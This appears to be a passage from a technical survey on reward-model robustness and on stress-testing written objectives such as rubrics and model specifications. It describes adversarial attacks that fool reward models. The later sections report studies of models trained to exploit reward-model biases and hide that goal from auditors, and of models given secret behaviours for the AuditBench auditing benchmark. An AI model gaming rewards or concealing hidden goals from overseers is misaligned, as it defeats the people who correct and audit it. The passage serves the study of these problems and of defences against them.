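Stronger training can slightly raise a reward model's loss on ordinary data. For the same 8-billion-parameter model, the loss on unedited held-out comparisons was 0.157 with ordinary training, 0.154 at medium strength and 0.158 at high strength. Average accuracy on two benchmarks was 66.9%, 67.8% and 67.1%, respectively. Agents trained with the high-strength model did about as well as those trained with the medium-strength one, and better than those trained with the ordinary model. A slightly higher loss on ordinary data can therefore be worth accepting if the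 training makes the reward model harder to exploit.

### When the attacker finds nothing

If an adversary attacks a retrained reward model on a fair sample of 128 prompts and fails every time, the adversary's true success rate is below about 2.3% with 95% confidence. This limit applies only to that adversary with that amount of search.

Tamber and colleagues trained a search model to resist scrambled text. An attacker limited to 128 steps fooled it only 9.3% of the time, but one allowed 512 steps and four times as many candidates per step fooled it 78.0% of the time. Loosening the limits on what an attacker can write can matter as much as giving it more steps. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) dropped the requirement that answers be readable, and 97.6% to 100% of its trained attacker's answers outscored good reference answers on a top-ranked reward model,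 while random text never did.

Even unlimited search can miss an error that both scoring models share. Write each model's score as true quality $q$, plus a shared error $b$, plus an error of its own, so that $R_1 = q + b + e_1$ and $R_2 = q + b + e_2$. The shared error cancels in the plain difference. With Adv-RM's weights it does worse than cancel:

$$R_1 - \lambda R_2 = (1-\lambda)(q + b) + e_1 - \lambda e_2$$

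With $\lambda = 10$, when both models overrate an answer by one point, the shared error lowers the adversary's reward by nine points. The search therefore steers away from shared errors, which an ensemble cannot correct. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) gives another reason for caution about disagreement, citing work by Gleave and Irving in which choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement was no better than choosing them at random.

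Bukharin and colleagues concede that their method, Adv-RM, can miss answers that every reward model scores too highly, and they call for better ways to recognise unusual text. Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results on flattery and code to biases the reward models share, and propose the auditor as a remedy. The auditor helps when the activations separate honest answers from exploits. Beigi and colleagues accept that it may fail when an exploit resembles the answers people preferred in the data, or when those data are flawed.

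Retraining can also create new weaknesses. Tamber and colleagues trained reward models on shifted word representations at three strengths. At two of those strengths, the success rate of attacks that insert sentences rose from 2.3% to about 4%. The same two models became more resistant to scrambled text and word swaps, so a test limited to those attacks would have shown only an improvement. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025), which also searches for failures and retrains on them, does not claim that this kind of repair makes a model robust to all attacks.

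All these opponents search for bad answers with high scores. They are not rewarded for finding good answers with low scores, although an agent trained on those scores will learn to avoid such answers. A reward model that scores short summaries too low could pass every one of these attacks and still teach the summariser to pad. Finding this error requires a search for answers that people like but the reward model scores low.

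The search also depends on the source of its correct labels. If the raters whose labels trained the reward model also judge the attacks, they will probably miss any mistake it learned from them. Better instructions might help, and researchers can stress-test written specifications to look for faults in such instructions before anyone trains on them.

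## Adversarial critique of written objectives

The instructions that human raters follow are a written objective, and developers now also train language models on such texts more directly. A rubric lists criteria for judging answers to one prompt. A constitution or model specification is longer and describes how a model should behave in general. Critics can look for faults in these texts before training starts, whereas a reward model's errors are hidden in its weights.

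### How a text becomes a reward

With a rubric, a language model called the grader decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, turn these decisions into a reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$:

$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

Here $s_k$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_k$ is negative when the criterion describes a fault. Suppose a rubric for summaries gives 5 points for stating the poster's problem, 3 for stating what advice the poster wants, and $-4$ for any detail that is not in the post. An accurate summary that states both earns $(5+3)/8 = 1$. The same summary with an invented detail earns $(5+3-4)/8 = 0.5$. Training then uses this score like any other reward.

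*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) reviews several ways of using longer documents in training. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and later supplies the reward by judging answers against the same principles. Rule-based rewards break a document into yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains profanity", and combine the results into a score. Deliberative alignment teaches a model to reason through the document before it answers. Anthropic uses the constitution for its Claude models at various stages of training, including to write synthetic data and rank responses (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*).

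### What can be wrong with the text

Two reasonable rules can contradict each other. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, an assistant that transforms a user's text should change only what the user asked it to change, and code that it produces should normally run. If a user supplies code with a syntax error, asks only for explanatory comments, and wants nothing but code in the reply, the assistant cannot follow both rules. The reward will still favour one of them. If a rubric gives 3 points for the first and 2 for the second, the agent learns to follow the first every time, even though the people who wrote the rubric may never have considered which rule should take priority.

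A written objective can also be incomplete. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a chemistry question whose rubric awards 9 points for mentioning that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky, so an answer that adds irrelevant facts earns as much as a concise one. Other objectives are ambiguous. When Zhang and colleagues asked models about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one stressed fairness and another stressed the market. Both answers could be defended as reasonable readings of the rule to take an objective point of view.

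Finally, an answer can meet a criterion without having the quality the criterion is meant to measure. Rezaei and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents learned to praise their own answers, for example by saying that the following advice was the most relevant. Graders often accepted these claims. In such cases, the criterion may be sound and the grader may be misapplying it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures these errors as the share of criteria that the training grader marks as met but a stronger grader from another model family marks as unmet. This is an estimate, because the stronger grader can also be wrong.

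### Setting principles against each other

Zhang and colleagues looked for faults in specifications by finding requests that models handle very differently. They started from 3,307 values that an earlier study had found in real conversations with Claude, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty", and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that forced a trade-off between the two values. It then wrote two more versions, one for each value, in which the user leaned towards that value. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. After removing refusals and incomplete outputs, the researchers had more than 410,000 scenarios, and they analysed a varied subset of about 300,000.

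Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible strategies for each value, from 0 for strongly opposing it to 6 for strongly favouring it, and the researchers had a model match every answer to a point on the scale. If $r_i^v$ is model $i$'s score on value $v$, the disagreement on request $x$ is the larger of two standard deviations:

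$$D(x) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \mathrm{std}\big(r_1^v, \dots, r_{12}^v\big)$$

Zhang and colleagues counted disagreement of 1.5 or more as high. Six models at 3 and six at 6 would just reach that threshold, while ten at 3 and two at 6 would give 1.1. In more than 220,000 scenarios, at least one pair of models differed significantly, and in more than 70,000, most of the models diverged.

These disagreements can also come from differences in training or company policy. To link them to faults in a written specification, Zhang and colleagues checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each answer, which failed if at least two of them called it non-compliant or ambiguous. The researchers paid particular attention to cases where all five models failed, because if five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be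 no answer that follows them.

| 1,000 scenarios drawn from | At least one model fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| all scenarios | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| high disagreement among the twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| high disagreement among OpenAI's five | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The share of scenarios in which all five failed rose from 0.7% where the OpenAI models disagreed least to 9.7% where they disagreed most. Disagreement is therefore a good guide to which scenarios to examine. But at least one answer passed in about nine out of ten of even the most disputed scenarios, so the 70,000 divergent cases contain far fewer contradictions than that.

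The judges were also an uncertain measure, since any two of them agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues found that most of these disagreements came from different readings of the specification, so they are also evidence that it is ambiguous. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 accepted the resulting outline because it contained no false statements, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out established theories made it inaccurate.

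The test can miss faults on which the models agree. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification said that no topic was off limits and included an example of helping with a tobacco company's business plan. Disagreement alone would not have revealed this tension between factual accuracy and open discussion. Agreement among the judges that answers comply can also hide a gap in the specification. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the models refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges found every answer compliant, so the specification gave no reason to prefer the more useful ones.

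### Critique models as testers

Disagreement between models is indirect evidence, so a more direct approach is to have a language model criticise the written objective. Earlier critique models evaluated answers instead. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) trained models to write critiques of summaries. These critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that other people had planted to mislead them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques. The measurements also suggested that a large model may be able to detect a flaw that its critique leaves out.

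*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) applied the idea to code. On naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the critics caught more bugs than paid reviewers did. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead a reviewer into making a new mistake. Teams of a person and a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

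Invented faults are a bigger problem when the object of criticism is a long document full of exceptions. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, examined the August 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. They divided it into 405 rules, each with a condition $P$ for when it applies and a requirement $Q$ for what the assistant must then do. Two rules are inconsistent if there is a situation $s$ in which both apply and no behaviour satisfies both requirements:

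$$\exists s:\ P_i(s) \wedge P_j(s) \wedge \mathrm{UNSAT}\big(Q_i(s),\, Q_j(s)\big)$$

The comparison covers only rules with the same level of authority, because the Model Spec already gives higher-level rules precedence over lower ones. Xie and colleagues grouped the rules by topic and had Claude Opus 5 examine each group five times. For every reported conflict, the model had to describe a concrete situation, explain why both rules applied, and argue that nothing in the surrounding text, including examples and exceptions, resolved it. Two people then checked the reports.

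| What the critic received | Justification required | Reports | Confirmed | Cost per confirmed fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole document, as a single prompt | no | 16 | 0 | none confirmed |
| whole document, with a coding agent | no | 9 | 0 | none confirmed |
| rules grouped by section | yes | 8 | 1 | $63.94 |
| rules grouped by topic | no | 221 | 3 | $15.82 |
| rules grouped by topic | yes | 13 | 5 | $11.12 |

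The last two rows show how much checking time requiring a justification saves. At ten minutes per report, a person would need about 37 hours to check 221 reports and about two hours to check 13. Most of the false reports did not account for an exception, an example or an answer that would have satisfied both rules. Grouping by topic helped because conflicting rules were often in different sections.

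In one of the five confirmed cases, a developer wants only the translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" because a program will read the output. One rule forbids comments in such output, while another requires the assistant to point out false premises. Another confirmed case is less convincing. Under one rule, the assistant *may* follow norms of politeness to avoid worsening concerns about self-image, and under the other, it should not flatter the user. The assistant can comply with both by not using the permission, so the rules do not conflict under the formal definition.

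The method's precision of 38.5% also does not measure how many contradictions it missed. The list of candidates reached 13 only on the fifth and last pass, so further passes might have found more. A search for contradictions cannot find a value that the authors left out.

### How developers revise a specification

Xie and colleagues sent their five cases to the Model Spec's developers, who responded positively and began internal discussions. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), revisions usually start from public feedback, new capabilities, changes in policy, or problems found in testing, including passages that reasonable readers interpret differently. Anyone in the company can propose a change, and people from several departments approve the final text. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) present a companion set of tests that measure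 how well models follow the document.

The written objective can also adapt to the agent. When training produces behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, OpenAI changes either the behaviour or the text. Changing the text is right if the behaviour exposed a bad rule. But if editors rewrite a rule to fit a habit the model picked up by chance, measured compliance rises even though the model has not improved. A compliance score alone cannot distinguish these cases, so it matters that people decide whether to change the behaviour or the text.

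Models can also help write the objectives. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors. The agent then has some influence over the objective developers will use to train its successors, much as in the learning processes that Armstrong and colleagues call influenceable. A model would have a reason to steer the text only if training rewarded it for comments that made later objectives easier to satisfy.

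### Rubrics that change during training

Rubrics can change much faster than specifications. A fixed rubric becomes less useful once most of the agent's answers meet its criteria, because answers with equal scores give the agent nothing to learn from. It also cannot anticipate every bad habit that training will produce. Rezaei and colleagues therefore add new criteria at every training step:

1. The current agent writes eight answers to a prompt, and a control model writes eight more. The control is either the initial model or the agent from the previous step.
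2. Another language model compares the answers in pairs, and turns differences that the rubric does not cover into new criteria with weights.
3. It merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The grader scores the agent's answers on the human-written and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the agent.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model in this way. The table gives its win rates on two tests of open-ended answers.

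| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Fixed human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| New criteria from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| New criteria from pairs, initial model as control | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
| New criteria from pairs, previous agent as control | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

Comparing pairs worked better than examining answers one at a time, but much of the large gains in the first column came from longer answers. Fixed rubrics raised the plain win rate by 16 points but barely changed the length-adjusted rate. New criteria from pairs added 2.4 to 3.5 points to the length-adjusted rate. On hard science questions, accuracy rose from 36.2% with fixed rubrics to 38.1% with the previous agent as control. The improvement is consistent but modest. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution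 of Policy and Rubric* (2026) reports similar gains, with averages 2.0 and 2.9 points above those from fixed rubrics written by two different language models.

Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. Suppose that true quality is a weighted sum of many criteria, some of them missing from the rubric. The policy gradient computed from the rubric then differs from the true gradient by at most

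$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}\ \cdot\ \|w_{\text{missing}}\|_1$$

where the last factor is the total size of the missing weights. Finding a missing criterion lowers this limit. But the result assumes that every criterion in the rubric is a true one. If the rubric also contains false criteria, the same argument gives a limit proportional to $\|w_{\text{missing}}\|_1 + \|w_{\text{false}}\|_1$, so a revision that adds more error than it removes makes the limit worse.

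Revised rubrics can drift when the comparing model mistakes a flaw for a strength. If the agent has begun to write confident but unsupported claims and the model takes them for expertise, "gives definite answers" may become a criterion. Comparing two answers with the same flaw will not reveal it, which is also true of the comparisons that train reward models. Using the previous agent as the control makes slowly developing habits easier to miss, because successive versions differ very little. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), which uses a language model to choose between competing rubrics, acknowledges that the model may misjudge answers it cannot verify, such as complex code.

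Rezaei and colleagues limit drift by restarting from the human-written rubric at each step, so that mistaken criteria do not accumulate. The new criteria can still outweigh the human-written ones. If the human-written criteria have a total weight of 20 and eight new ones have a weight of 3 each, they account for only 20 of the 44 available points. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria in response to the agent's errors but preserves what the initial rubric was meant to require.

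*EvoRubrics* (2026) goes further and trains the model that writes the rubrics together with the agent, which makes the rubric writer another learning component that could come to share the agent's mistakes. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that revision during training reacts only to behaviour that has already appeared. It instead repairs the rubric before training begins, using a simulated agent that games it. This resembles the adversarial training of reward models in Adv-RM, except that people can read the repaired objective.

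### Auditing the goal a model has acquired

A model may not learn the goal that a sound text describes, just as the CoinRun agent learned to run right although its reward was correct. An alignment audit therefore tests the trained model. In 2025, Marks and colleagues organised an auditing game, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025). They first trained a model on synthetic documents about some 50 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films or contain needless decimal places. They then trained it to exploit these biases and conceal this. Four human teams investigated the model, and the methods they developed informed later audits of production models.

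Two of the techniques got around the model's training in concealment by having it write as someone other than the assistant. Information about the biases appeared in 1.2% of samples when the model wrote the user's next message, and in 11.4% when it continued a third-person description of the assistant's strange behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the training with the openly available Llama 3.3 70B. The new model also exploited five biases it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned a general goal of pleasing reward models as well as a list of habits. After training in concealment, it almost never confessed, and both techniques failed. The researchers found a feature in the model, a recurring pattern of activity, that appeared when it exploited a bias. Without human teams, they could not tell whether this feature would have led an auditor to the hidden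 goal.

To test more than a single model, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery and secret political loyalties. An automated investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the tested model to complete, raised this to 58.0%.

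Success depended heavily on how the model had learned the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour. The gains were much smaller for models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, and largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger training against confession. Goals that arise by accident in reinforcement learning are probably more like behaviours learned from examples, since nobody writes documents describing them. The scoring also does not count the nine or more wrong guesses in each run, and every model had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model.

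### Shared blind spots and independent critics

A model that criticises its own written objective may fail to detect the objective's flaws. Training on that objective has shaped how the model judges answers, so a value the objective omits may be missing from the critic too. Self-rewarding models have a similar problem.

As with ensembles of reward models, adding critics helps only if they miss different faults. Suppose each critic misses 30% of faults. If their misses are independent, three critics together miss only 2.7%. Now suppose all critics miss the same 20% of faults, and each independently misses 12.5% of the rest. Each critic still misses 30%, but three together miss 20.2%, and adding more critics that miss the same 20% cannot bring this below 20%.

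*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) uses judge models from different companies to apply a written policy to real conversations. Editors use the judges' disagreements to find passages that need work. The judges come from different companies because models from one family share biases, which makes their agreement poor evidence that a passage is clear. A person accepts or rejects each proposed change to the text.

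Different companies' models are not fully independent either. In the stress test by Zhang and colleagues, the values came from conversations with Claude, two of the three models that wrote the requests were Claude models, and Claude 4 Opus wrote the scales for the answers. The test covered twelve models from four companies, but a concern that Claude rarely expresses had little chance of appearing in it.

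The objection is weaker for contradictions than for omissions. In Xie and colleagues' study, GPT-6 Astra, a model from the company that wrote the Model Spec, produced findings similar to those of Claude Opus 5. Any careful reader can spot a contradiction because both rules are in the text, but only someone who already cares about a missing value will notice its omission.

People can supply some of that independence, and they can reject invented faults, as the reviewers did with 8 of the 13 reports on the Model Spec. Models can find faults that people overlook, such as the contradictions that remained in the Model Spec after dozens of people had contributed to it. But human editors may overlook the gaps in a text they wrote themselves, and a persuasive critique can convince them of a fault that does not exist. Comments from users and people with other values are therefore more likely to reveal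 an omission than another review by the same editors.
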